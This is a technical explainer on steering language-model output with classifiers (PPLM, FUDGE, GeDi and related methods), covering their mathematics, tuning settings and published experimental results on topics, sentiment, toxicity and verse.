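Users normally control PPLM's strength through α, which is not an exponent on the classifier's probability. Raising p(a|x) to the power ω multiplies both its logarithm and the gradient of that logarithm by ω. With n = 1, dividing by the gradient's length cancels this factor, so the update stays the same except that the KL penalty has relatively less weight. With n = 1.5, the classifier's step is multiplied by 1/√ω, so cubing the classifier's probability would shorten each step by about 42 percent.

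For very small steps, doubling α roughly squares the ratio p̃/p, because the logits change almost in proportion to the change in the cache. But this ratio comes from shifting the cache in a particular direction, and it may not match the classifier's probabilities for individual tokens. With larger steps, the logits no longer change even roughly in proportion to the cache. So there is no general formula for converting a step size into ω, and the same α can have different effects on different models, classifiers and prefixes.

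The published settings differ accordingly:

| Setting | Six topics | Religion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Updates per token | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Exponent n on the gradient's length | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| KL coefficient λ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing exponent γ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Dathathri and colleagues steered a text beginning "The potato" towards science, using different step sizes. A step size of 0.0001 produced an ordinary paragraph about an edible plant. At 0.01 the text cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discussed electron spin resonance. At 0.05 it broke down after one sentence into "experiment experiment experiment", and at 0.1 it did so within a few words. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition in their examples, and the altered start was enough to keep the text on science.

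The safe range also depends on the prefix. Unlikely combinations, such as a text about a chicken steered towards politics, needed two or three times the usual step size. Only some of these samples were coherent. An announcement about a pizza restaurant, steered towards space, ended by offering "an outdoor space space".

### Why PPLM does not sample from p(x|a)

The image method of Nguyen and colleagues, which inspired PPLM, is an approximate form of Langevin sampling. In its basic form, each step is

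x ← x + ε · ∇log p(x|a) + noise

The gradient pulls towards both typical images and the class. If the noise has the right size for the step, a long run visits images approximately in proportion to p(x|a). The full algorithm also rejects some of its moves to correct the error from taking steps of finite length. Nguyen and colleagues left out the rejections and accepted the error.

Unlike a Langevin sampler, PPLM adds no noise to the cache, so the only randomness is in the choice of each token. Extra updates therefore bring the cache closer to a maximum of the objective, which makes the number of updates another setting for steering strength. A Langevin sampler needs many updates to draw samples in the right proportions. PPLM also normalises the gradient, which discards information a Langevin sampler needs about how steep the target distribution is.

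Another difference is that a Langevin sampler for images keeps revising the whole image, whereas PPLM never revises a token after sampling it. If it has written "The film was dull", it can only change the direction of the text that follows. Also, p(x|a) is a distribution over texts, but PPLM updates a cache, which may end up in a state no text would produce. Madotto, Molino and Liu write that PPLM is "approximately implementing" the sampler and acknowledge important differences. Bayes' rule motivates the two terms in PPLM's objective, but nothing ensures that the output follows p(x|a), even with a perfect classifier.

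### Results on GPT-2

PPLM can also use its attribute model to rank samples. It generates ten, discards those that are too repetitive, and keeps the ones with the highest attribute score. A sample is too repetitive if the average of its Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 scores is below 0.85 for topics or 0.9 for sentiment. This reranking works with or without gradient steering, so Dathathri and colleagues tested each alone and both together. Nine professional annotators compared the texts in pairs for relevance and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

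| Variant | Topic relevance | Fluency, topics | Sentiment accuracy | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient. Reranking kept three of every ten samples. If each sample had an independent 11.1 percent chance of being on topic, a perfect ranking would have left about 36 percent of the kept samples on topic. Ranking by the word list left only 15.8 percent, so the list is poor at identifying on-topic samples. The same list gives a useful direction for steering, probably because a cache that makes *telescope* likely also makes much other scientific language likely.

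Steering alone helped much more with positive text than with negative text. Annotators judged 3.7 percent of GPT-2's unsteered samples from these openings to be positive and 34.8 percent to be negative. Steering alone raised these figures to 41.5 and 37.8 percent. Reranking alone raised the positive figure to 28.1 percent, which is close to its limit, because at a rate of 3.7 percent only about 31 percent of batches of ten contain a positive sample. Steering puts more positive samples in the batch and reranking picks them out, which helps explain why the combination reached 74.8 percent for positive text and 72.6 percent for negative text.

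Steering alone lowered fluency by three quarters of a point on the sentiment task. Perplexity did not reflect the drop. It was 42.1 for the base model and 41.8 with steering. Reranking recovered half a point, perhaps because steering badly damages some samples and leaves others intact. In a smaller test with a clickbait classifier, steering alone produced clickbait 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent for the base model and 60.7 percent for steering with reranking.

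Results also varied widely by topic. With steering and reranking together, relevance rose from 20 to 69 percent for politics but only from 4 to 27 percent for the military. The military word list is long and includes *leave*, *major*, *hospital* and *general*, so a text can use many of its words without mentioning an army.

PPLM with reranking scored 47.8 percent on topics, compared with 35.7 percent for a weighted-decoding baseline. In a separate comparison, it was roughly level with CTRL, which has more than four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that PPLM steered. PPLM scored 56 percent on topics to CTRL's 50 percent, and 70 percent on sentiment to CTRL's 76.7 percent. The sentiment comparison used 30 CTRL texts, so the gap amounts to two texts.

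In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They varied the step size and the number of updates together and found that replies lost fluency once both passed a threshold. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the right sentiment was smaller for negative replies than for positive ones, which DialoGPT tended to write anyway. Across six attributes, the steering classifier classified 73 percent of PPLM's replies as having the target attribute, while separately trained classifiers did so for only 50 percent. Differences in training data may explain some of that gap, but one would also expect a gap if the updates partly exploit the steering classifier's mistakes.

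Madotto and colleagues also found PPLM far too slow for conversation, since it took 148.5 seconds per token on their graphics card. They therefore used its replies to train small added layers, one set per attribute. With these layers, generation took 0.123 seconds per token and the share of replies accepted by the separate classifiers rose to 70 percent, but the wording was less varied.

### The 2022 re-examination

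*PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes an attempt to reproduce one of the original examples, a text beginning "The potato" steered towards the military. With the released notebook's default settings, only one of three texts contained a military word, and that text seemed to be more about cooking. With a larger step size and KL coefficient, all three contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes.

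The setups being compared are not quite the same. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that the main release uses a different GPT-2 model and classifier from the paper's, and that the best settings differ by roughly a factor of five. These differences may explain some of the weaker results. They also confirm that a step size carries over poorly from one setup to another.

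The researchers then drew 400 random combinations of step size, KL coefficient, γ and the number of tokens for which the updates continue. For each combination, they generated five 20-token texts from each of 31 pairs of prompt and word list. Higher values of all four settings went with lower perplexity, while lower values of γ and the step size went with more distinct word sequences. They concluded that fluency trades off against variety and that PPLM needs careful tuning. But strong steering may have lowered perplexity by making the text repeat itself, as beam search does. If so, the two measures disagree because repetitive text gets a low perplexity.

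They also compared word lists with prompts. A list of 50 machine-learning terms without a prompt produced vaguely technical text that was not about machine learning, while the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." without a list produced text about machine learning. Similarly, a list of question words without a prompt never produced a question, but the prompt "What" with a list containing only a question mark often did. They show only selected examples and report no scores, but the pattern held in all three of their tests.

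The word list's formula causes part of the trouble. The gradient of log Σ p̃(w) is an average of the gradients of log p̃(w) for the individual words, weighted by each word's share of the list's total probability. If *sport* has a probability of 0.001 and three technical words have 0.00001 each, *sport* gets 97 percent of the weight. The ICLR Blog Track researchers tried such a list (*sport*, *classify*, *representation* and *instance*), and most of the output was about sport. When they multiplied each word's probability inside the sum by a chosen factor, larger for rarer words, the text moved towards technical subjects.

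Their last experiment used a list of the most common English words to try to make texts easier to read. With the 1,000 most common words, the share of words from the list rose from 61 to 79 percent. Readability hardly changed. The steered texts scored as slightly easier than the unsteered ones on one standard formula and as harder on another. When the researchers raised the step size to 0.2, PPLM began sentences with lowercase letters, because the list contained no capitalised words.

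## Scoring each candidate token with a classifier of unfinished text

PPLM steers by changing the cache, so it does not have to score every candidate token, but it does not guarantee that its texts follow p(x|a). Scoring every candidate guarantees this if the classifier correctly estimates, from the unfinished text, the probability that the finished text will have attribute a.

### The exact token rule

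With its constant included, Bayes' rule multiplies the base model's probability for the next token x_t, after the prefix x_{1:t−1}, by the factor

p(a | x_{1:t}) / p(a | x_{1:t−1})

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a sampler can drop it and renormalise.

Multiplying the steered probabilities of all n tokens cancels the intermediate classifier terms, because each step's numerator is the next step's denominator. The result is p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a), which equals p(x|a) by Bayes' rule. A sampler that applies this factor at every token therefore draws exactly from p(x|a) without discarding any texts.

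The difficulty is all in the prefix classifier's term, p(a | x_{1:t}), which is an average over everything the base model might write next:

p(a | x_{1:t}) = Σ p(x_{t+1:n} | x_{1:t}) · p(a | x_{1:n})

The sum runs over all continuations x_{t+1:n}. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls it the expected attribute probability and points out that the number of terms grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10^94 continuations.

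The right score for a prefix depends on which model will finish the text. Suppose the base model continues "The film was never" with *dull* 70 percent of the time and with *funny* 30 percent of the time, and a classifier of finished sentences gives "never dull" 0.95 and "never funny" 0.05. The prefix should then score 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. With a base model that wrote *dull* only 20 percent of the time and *funny* the other 80 percent, the same prefix should score 0.23.

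### Judging the fragment instead of the outcome

Without the averaging, a classifier trained on finished sentences can misjudge a fragment. If *never* mostly occurred in complaints in its training data, it might give "The film was never" a score of 0.2, and steering would then suppress *never* even though it usually leads to praise in this context. Some attributes aren't present at all until the text is finished. A line of verse doesn't rhyme until its last word, so a classifier that scores only the text so far has no rhyme to detect before then.

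*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this point for scorers trained on human preferences between complete texts. Such training does not constrain the scores of partial texts. In the paper's extreme example, a scorer gives every unfinished text a score of zero and every complete text the correct score. This scorer fits the training data perfectly but steers only the last token.

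They also compared scorers trained on complete texts with scorers trained on prefixes. With greedy token selection, GPT-2's summaries of Reddit posts had an average reward of 1.57 using the complete-text scorer and 2.06 using the prefix scorer. The two scorers tied on a dialogue task. In English–German translation, steering with the complete-text scorer lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, while the prefix scorer raised it to 33.2. The error margins for BLEU are about 3.5 points, so the summary results are better evidence.

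Dathathri and colleagues had already tried the token rule with a classifier of finished sentences, as a baseline for PPLM. For each candidate, they multiplied GPT-2's probability by the probability from PPLM's sentiment classifier, then sampled from the top five tokens. Annotators found the intended sentiment in 18.9 percent of the texts, compared with 19.3 percent for unsteered GPT-2. Both scored 52.2 percent on a separate sentiment classifier.

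The averages combine opposite changes for positive and negative text. Steering towards positive text raised the share of positive samples from 3.7 to 22.2 percent. Steering towards negative text seems to have backfired, as the share of negative samples fell from 34.8 to 15.6 percent.

A weight of only 1 can't explain that fall, because exact conditioning at ω = 1 is often weak but never makes the attribute rarer. The classifier is a more likely cause, since it was trained on whole sentences but was used here to score fragments. It also averages the hidden states of all tokens, so the fortieth token contributes only a fortieth of the average, and the candidates end up with similar scores. The shortlist had only five tokens, compared with ten for unsteered text, which left little to choose from. Perplexity fell from 42.1 to 31.7, a sign that the text was more predictable.

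The annotation may also account for some of the fall. Annotators compared texts in pairs, always pairing the baseline's texts with those from PPLM with reranking, but pairing the unsteered texts with both those and texts from weaker methods. The separate figures for positive and negative are rough because there were only 45 texts per sentiment.

The weight probably still mattered. If two candidates score 0.30 and 0.33, a weight of 1 changes their relative probability by 10 percent, while a weight of 10 changes it by a factor of 2.6. But a larger weight would also have amplified the classifier's mistakes about fragments. Dathathri and colleagues used only a weight of 1 in this baseline, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

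### Training on every prefix

Yang and Klein designed FUDGE to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. They cut off a labelled text after each token in turn and give every fragment the label of the finished text. A common fragment therefore appears many times, with a mix of positive and negative labels. The classifier minimises its error by outputting the share of positive labels for that fragment. This share is the average over continuations that the token rule needs, so there is no need to compute the sum over continuations.

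That average is over the continuations in the training data, which may differ from the base model's. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain technical conditions, this kind of training finds the base model's own average if the training texts were generated by the base model. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein met that requirement with ten million texts sampled from GPT-2. For formality they used sentences written by people, so the classifier learned how people's sentences tend to end.

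The mismatch may be tolerable, since Mudgal and colleagues found that a prefix scorer trained for one small PaLM 2 model still worked with two other models in the family. They also found FUDGE-style training noisy, because each prefix is paired with only one outcome. Their alternative uses the fact that a prefix's probability of leading to text with the attribute equals the average of that probability one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. Its predictions of the length of finished responses were much less noisy than those of a FUDGE-style scorer.

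*FUDGE* generates each token in four steps:

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution, and FUDGE keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
2. The classifier scores the prefix extended by each of the 200 candidates.
3. FUDGE adds the logarithm of each score to the candidate's logit.
4. It renormalises and chooses the next token.

The classifiers are small recurrent networks that take the text itself as input. FUDGE needs the base model's output probabilities but no gradients, so it can also steer a model whose parameters are unavailable, such as GPT-3 in 2021. Each classifier works with any base model that splits text into the same tokens.

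With this shortlist, a token ranked 201st can never appear, however well it suits the attribute. This limit did little harm in the topic experiments. The main measure of success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

### Results on verse, topics and translation

The couplet task gave each system the first line of a closing couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. One first line ended in *fear*, and FUDGE continued with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Writing *clear* right after "That's" would have completed the rhyme but left the line two syllables short. *Pretty* doesn't rhyme with *fear*, and was useful only because a rhyming word could follow it and complete the line.

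For topics, Yang and Klein measured success by the average number of distinct words per text from a held-out list. They built the list from near-synonyms of the words used for steering, so repeating the steering words does not raise the score. Human raters also compared FUDGE with each competing method in pairs.

| Method | Correct couplets | Held-out topic words per text | Rated on topic | FUDGE's rating in the same pairs |
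|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.22 | 16% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned conditional model | 21% | 0.28 | 24% | 76% |
| Raising listed words directly | not tested | 0.14 | 49% | 75% |
| PPLM without reranking | 0% | 0.48 | 45% | 74% |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.59 | – | – |

The couplet result is striking because the ten million training texts contained essentially no correct couplets. The text lost some quality, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 70.9 and the estimated probability that a line was grammatical falling from 0.52 to 0.44. Shakespeare's own lines passed the checker only 45 percent of the time, mainly because it rejects loose rhymes, elided syllables and words missing from its dictionary.

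Yang and Klein found that PPLM's classifiers, which read GPT-2's last hidden layer, were very poor at detecting metre and rhyme. PPLM might therefore have failed even with perfect foresight, so its score of zero doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead.

On topics, FUDGE's lead over PPLM in held-out words is modest (p = 0.04), but the human ratings clearly favour it. Its fluency was slightly higher, at 4.16 against 4.05 out of 5. The word-raising baseline rewards topic words only at the moment they appear, by adding 4 to the logit of every listed word, which multiplies the word's probability by about 55. As a result, many texts collapsed into strings such as "imports of imports of imports". Raters still marked half of the baseline's texts as on topic, but gave them only 2.50 for fluency.

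The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversation into more formal English. With a translation model already fine-tuned on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU changed little (22.03 to 22.18). Running the translations through a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to 9.63, because the translations lost much of their meaning.

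The small gain in formality is consistent with a weight of 1, especially because the translator always chose the most probable token. But FUDGE also used a weight of 1 for the couplets, where it raised the success rate from 0 to 44 percent. A weight of 1 can therefore still produce a large gain when the classifier clearly separates good candidates from hopeless ones.

### Several attributes at once

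For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and added all three log-probabilities to the logits. This multiplies the probabilities:

p(a_1, a_2, a_3 | x_{1:t}) = p(a_1 | x_{1:t}) · p(a_2 | x_{1:t}) · p(a_3 | x_{1:t})

The equation holds only if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Suppose half the continuations of some prefix are political and toxic, and the other half are neither. A continuation then has a 0.5 probability of being political and a 0.5 probability of being non-toxic. The product is 0.25, but the true probability of a political, non-toxic continuation is zero.

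Weng and colleagues assume that attributes are independent given the finished text, which is easier to defend than independence given the unfinished text. A reader can usually judge a finished text's politics and toxicity separately, and for attributes that a rule decides, such as rhyme and metre, the assumption holds automatically. The attribute probabilities must still be multiplied for each finished text before averaging over continuations. Averaging each attribute separately and then multiplying the averages would again assume independence given the unfinished text.

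Separate classifiers are still convenient, because three of them can serve any combination of three attributes, whereas a class-conditional language model needs training data that covers the combinations. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022) trains a single auxiliary model to turn the results of a yes-or-no test on the whole text into guidance for each token. A test that checked several requirements together would therefore need no independence assumption.

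### A weight under another name

Yang and Klein decline to scale their classifiers' outputs, but FUDGE's topic control contains a setting that does much the same. Its classifier estimates q_j, the probability that the j-th word on a topic list will appear in the rest of the text. For a list of N words, FUDGE adds

(λ/N) · Σ_j log q_j

to each candidate's logit. The candidate's probability is thus multiplied by (q_1 · q_2 · … · q_N)^(λ/N). If the words are independent, the product in brackets is the probability that every word on the list will appear, and λ/N is the weight ω on that attribute.

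With λ = 4, the weight is 0.22 for the 18-word space list and about 0.09 for the 47-entry politics list. Weights this far below 1 make sense because the attribute requires a passage to contain every word on the list, and hardly any passage about space contains "galaxy", "comet", "astronaut" and the other 15 words.

Yang and Klein derive the formula differently. They count a text as on topic if it contains λ words drawn at random from the list, where each word has a λ/N chance of being drawn. The formula is then the expected sum of the drawn words' log-probabilities. But the probability that a randomly drawn set of words will appear is an average of probabilities, and averaging logarithms gives a different number. For example, with λ = 1 and two words whose probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001, the average probability is 0.25, but the formula gives 0.007 because the unlikely word lowers the whole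 score.

In practice, Yang and Klein used λ to control the strength of conditioning, as they write in their appendix, and chose 4 after trying several values on a list of fantasy words. Raising λ from 2 to 4 to 8 increased the number of held-out topic words from 0.49 to 0.59 to 0.76, but it also increased perplexity from 38.6 to 40.7 to 56.5.

### One pass per candidate

An ordinary classifier takes one text and returns one probability, so comparing 50,000 possible next tokens means processing 50,000 extended prefixes at each step. Scoring only a shortlist of tokens makes this practical. FUDGE's 420 topic samples of 80 tokens each still required about 6.7 million candidate scores, but its classifiers are so small that the run took 15 minutes on one graphics card, compared with a few hours for PPLM.

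With larger classifiers, scoring soon takes up most of the computation. Rashid and colleagues scored only ten candidates per token. Their scorer was about half the size of the base model, GPT-2 large, and added 4.3 times the base model's computation. With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base model, the same scorer added 0.47 times. Scoring 200 candidates, as FUDGE does, would raise those figures to 86 and 9.4.

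Weng and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by replacing the base model's continuations with those of a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model trained to imitate the base model. In this model, each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the previous one. If the classifier is also simple, multiplying together one fixed number per token, they can compute the sum over all continuations exactly and do most of the work only once. Generation then takes about 1.1 times as long as it does without steering.

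Such a classifier cannot distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not" and is worse at recognising toxicity than a neural network. Yet in a toxicity test on GPT-2 large, the most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.187 on average with this method, 0.302 with FUDGE and 0.385 without steering. Exact averaging over approximate continuations may therefore matter more than a sophisticated classifier, although Weng and colleagues also sharpened the labels used to train theirs, which would make any method steer more strongly.

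## How GeDi builds its classifier from two conditional language models

An ordinary classifier needs a separate pass to score each candidate token, while a language model returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary in one pass. Krause and colleagues therefore built GeDi's classifier from a small class-conditional language model. They run the model on the prefix twice, once with a control code for the wanted attribute and once with a code for its opposite, then use Bayes' rule to turn the two sets of probabilities into a classifier score for every candidate.

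### Two passes for the whole vocabulary

Call the small model the guide, write its probabilities as p_θ, and let ā stand for the unwanted attribute. If the guide's training data held equal numbers of texts from both classes, then

p_θ(a | x_{1:t}) = p_θ(x_{1:t} | a) / [p_θ(x_{1:t} | a) + p_θ(x_{1:t} | ā)]

Each term on the right is a product of next-token probabilities, and the guide has already computed all but the last factor at earlier steps. Two passes, one for each code, compute the last factor for the whole vocabulary and can run in parallel. Both codes use the same network, so only one model needs training.

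Salesforce's *Generative-discriminative language modeling for controllable text generation*, a patent filing on the method, has the same formula in a form that is easier to analyse:

p_θ(a | x_{1:t}) = σ(L_t), with L_t = log r_1 + log r_2 + … + log r_t

r_j is the likelihood ratio of token j, its probability under the wanted code divided by its probability under the unwanted one. L_t is the total evidence for the attribute, added up token by token.

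The result is a true prefix classifier, because the guide's probability for a prefix under code a is the total probability of all texts of that class that begin with that prefix. This total already includes the average over continuations, which FUDGE has to learn from truncated texts. In both methods, the average is over continuations in the training data, which may differ from the base model's.

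Krause and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a guide trained on film reviews and the opening "The party was":

| Next word | Positive code | Negative code | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If this guide wrote text by itself under the positive code, it would choose *cinematic* more than twice as often as *amazing*, even though *cinematic* rarely describes a party. As a classifier, it gives *cinematic* a score of 0.5, the same as *okay*, because the word is equally common in praise and complaint. Steering therefore doesn't change the base model's relative probability of *cinematic* and *okay*. Whatever the two classes of training text have in common cancels out, leaving only the difference in sentiment.

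### The algorithm

GeDi keeps two running products, one for each code, and starts both at 1. At each position t it does the following:

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, GeDi multiplies each running product by the token's probability under the matching code and takes the t-th root.
3. It divides the result for the wanted code by the sum of the two results, which gives the classifier's probability for every candidate.
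4. It raises these probabilities to the power ω, multiplies them by the base model's probabilities and renormalises.
5. It chooses a token, by greedy decoding or by sampling.
6. It multiplies both running products by the chosen token's probabilities and moves on.

Like FUDGE, GeDi needs only the base model's next-token probabilities and a guide that splits text into the same tokens.

The t-th root in step 2 normalises for length by replacing σ(L_t) with σ(L_t/t), so the classifier uses the average evidence per token instead of the total. In a blog post about the method, Krause and colleagues give the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" a loss of 2.4 per token under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one. If the sentence has eight tokens, the total evidence is 8 × 0.5 = 4, and the classifier's probability without normalisation is σ(4), or 0.98. With normalisation it is σ(0.5),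 or 0.62.

The normalised figure is no longer the probability that the finished text will be positive. After 40 tokens with the same average difference, the unnormalised classifier gives a probability within a few billionths of 1, while the normalised one still gives 0.62.

### Is saturation a good reason to normalise?

Krause and colleagues normalise because the classifier otherwise drifts to 1 or 0 for every candidate and, they argue, gives no useful signal. They are right about the drift to 1. If the total evidence is +20, a neutral candidate and one that is ten times as likely under the wanted code as under the opposite code both score almost exactly 1, and even a weight of 30 changes their relative probability by less than one part in ten million.

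The argument fails when the classifier's probability is near 0. With total evidence of −20, the neutral candidate scores about 2 in a billion and the other about 20 in a billion. Only the ratio matters after renormalising, and it is still ten, which a weight of 30 raises to 10^30. In exact arithmetic, the signal is strongest near 0.

Raising a probability of 2 in a billion to the power 30 gives about 10^−261. This is far below the smallest number that single-precision arithmetic can represent, so a computer using it would round every candidate's value to zero. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids this.

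Without normalisation, the classifier steers very strongly when the text lacks the desired attribute and hardly at all once the text has it. A calibrated classifier should behave that way, but one that overcounts its evidence gives a probability near 1 too soon, so steering stops while the text could still lose the attribute. That seems a better reason for normalising than the loss of signal when the probability is near 0 or 1.

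### How hard a weight of 30 steers

The root shrinks the effect of each new token, which is why GeDi's weights look so large. Let P be the classifier's current probability, σ(L_t/t), and r the candidate's likelihood ratio. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so

d(ω · log P) / d(log r) = ω · (1 − P) / t

For candidates whose evidence changes P only slightly, steering therefore multiplies the base model's probability by roughly r^k, with

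k = ω(1 − P)/t

up to a constant that disappears in renormalising. With ω = 30, t = 20 and P = 0.5, the effective exponent k is 0.75. A token ten times as likely under the wanted code gains a factor of 5.6 over a neutral one by this approximation and 5.4 by the exact formula.

Without the root, the exponent would be ω(1 − P), which is 0.5 for plain Bayes' rule (ω = 1) at P = 0.5. So at any given P, GeDi's weight has the same effect as a weight of ω/t on an unnormalised classifier. A weight of 30 matches Bayes' rule at the thirtieth token and has a weaker effect after that. The size of the weight is therefore a poor guide to how many independent readers the classifier stands for.

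The table gives the effective exponent at P = 0.5 for the published weights.

| Weight | Used for | t = 20 | t = 50 | t = 100 | t = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Sentiment; toxicity with GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 90 | Toxicity with GPT-3 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 150 | Topics | 3.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The weight therefore has less effect as the text grows. If the earlier words are neutral, a weight of 30 multiplies the probability of *amazing* relative to *cinematic* by about 1,200 at the fourth token and by 1.4 at the hundredth.

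The effect of the weight ω depends heavily on whether the prompt's tokens count towards t, which is unclear in the paper. Krause and colleagues call t the "current sequence length", and their algorithm starts at t = 1 without treating a prompt separately. Their notation suggests that the prompt counts, because x_{1:t} has to include it if the base model is to continue from it. A prompt of 150 characters has perhaps 35 tokens. At a weight of 30, the exponent for the first new word is about 0.4 if those tokens count and 15 if they don't. A reimplementation in *FAST* (2022) keeps the context separate and sets t to the length of the output alone, so the same ω can have quite different effects in two programs called GeDi.

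GPT-3 got a larger weight because OpenAI's interface in 2021 returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most probable next tokens, so GeDi had to treat all the others as impossible. Krause and colleagues write that steering must be more aggressive under this limit. Tripling the weight shifts more probability among the 100 tokens, but it can't recover a harmless word that ranks 101st. Krause and colleagues give no reason for using a weight of 150 for topics.

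### The filter

GeDi also removes tokens that score low on the classifier. It ranks all tokens by the classifier's probability, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability in the weighted next-token distribution reaches 1 − ρ, and sets the rest to zero. The remaining tokens may hold as little as 30 percent of that distribution for sentiment (ρ = 0.7) and 20 percent for toxicity and topics (ρ = 0.8).

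In the film example with ω = 1, the ranking is *superb*, *fine*, *long*, *dull*. At ρ = 0.7 the filter keeps words until their combined share reaches 0.3. *Superb* has only 0.204, so *fine* stays in too, and after rescaling they have 0.24 and 0.76. At ρ = 0.8 a share of 0.2 is enough, so only *superb* is left. Greedy decoding would then choose *superb* instead of *fine*, with ω unchanged.

The weight has less effect as the text gets longer, but the filter does not weaken. Taking the t-th root changes the classifier's probabilities but not their order, so the filter ranks tokens by likelihood ratio at every position.

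GeDi ranks the whole vocabulary, including tokens to which the base model gives almost no probability. Such a token can have a high ratio by accident, since both of the guide's probabilities for it are tiny. The filter then keeps it and, by removing up to 80 percent of the rest, makes it up to five times more probable. *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) first cuts the vocabulary to the tokens that hold 90 percent of the base model's probability, and only then applies a filter like GeDi's, with a weight of 5.

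In sentiment tests by Liu and colleagues, GeDi produced the intended sentiment in 95.2 percent of texts by an automatic measure, compared with 63.9 percent for PPLM. But GeDi's perplexity was 75.8, compared with 17.0 for PPLM, and Liu and colleagues describe its text as usually incoherent. Krause and colleagues got perplexities between 13 and 27 for GeDi. Part of the difference may be because Liu and colleagues used openings only a few words long, such as "The painting", so the effective exponent would have been very high at the start of each text.

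### The 2020 version

The first version of GeDi trained its guide with two losses:

loss = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

L_g is the usual generative loss, the average negative log-probability per token under the correct code. L_d is a discriminative loss, −log p_θ(a|x), where a is the text's true class and p_θ(a|x) is computed from the guide's probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The generative loss rewards anything that helps the model predict a film review, and most of that, such as grammar or actors' names, is the same for positive and negative reviews. The discriminative loss rewards only differences between the codes. According to the patent filing, the discriminative loss improves classification, while the generative loss preserves fluency and may also give better calibrated probabilities.

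Krause and colleagues compared a mixed loss (λ = 0.6) with purely generative training (λ = 1). They report in their blog post that the mixed loss makes the guide a much stronger classifier and more effective at steering. However, the version published in 2021 used the generative loss alone and still steered sentiment strongly, so the mixed loss is at most a refinement.

The 2020 classifier also had a learned scale α, which multiplied the evidence before the sigmoid. The effective exponent is then αω(1 − P)/t, so a weight of 30 means the same in the 2020 and 2021 versions only if α is 1. In the 2020 filter, ρ was the share to keep, so 0.2 there corresponds to 0.8 in 2021. That filter also kept every token with a classifier probability above a threshold τ, normally 0.8.

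When Krause and colleagues used GeDi to steer away from toxicity, the generated texts tended to end early, presumably because a text that has ended can't become toxic. They fixed this by adding a prior for the non-toxic class, with a bias of 2, and raising τ to 0.97.

The fix probably worked because it reduced the effective exponent. If the bias of 2 adds to the log-odds of the non-toxic class, the classifier's probability for neutral text rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The factor 1 − P then falls from 0.5 to 0.12, which cuts the push towards slightly "cleaner" tokens, including the end marker, to about a quarter. The new threshold of 0.97 roughly cancels the effect of the bias on the filter. It corresponds to a log-odds of 3.5, which would be 1.5 without the bias, or a probability of 0.81.

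### Weight or filter?

In 2020 Krause and colleagues called the weighted posterior, which ω controls, the "most critical" of their two heuristics. A year later they removed each heuristic in turn and tuned the remaining system to about the same perplexity. They also tried replacing the guide with an LSTM, a small recurrent network that can score every candidate directly. They used a separate classifier to judge the generated texts.

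| Variant | Sentiment: label fidelity | Perplexity | Toxicity: share toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and filter | 96% | 13.5 | 8% | 10.9 |
| Weight only | 86% | 13.6 | 13% | 10.8 |
| Filter only | 95% | 13.3 | 24% | 10.7 |
| LSTM with both | 73% | 16.6 | 18% | 10.9 |

For sentiment, the filter accounted for nearly all of the effect, which contradicts the 2020 claim. Without the filter, the weight had to be raised to 600, and the result still fell nine points short. The combined run lists ω = 20 instead of the usual 30. For toxicity, a weight of 150 did better than the filter. The toxicity test had only 100 prompts, so the gap between 8 and 13 percent could be due to chance, and even the gap between 13 and 24 percent is uncertain. The 2021 paper concludes that combining the heuristics helps but is not critical.

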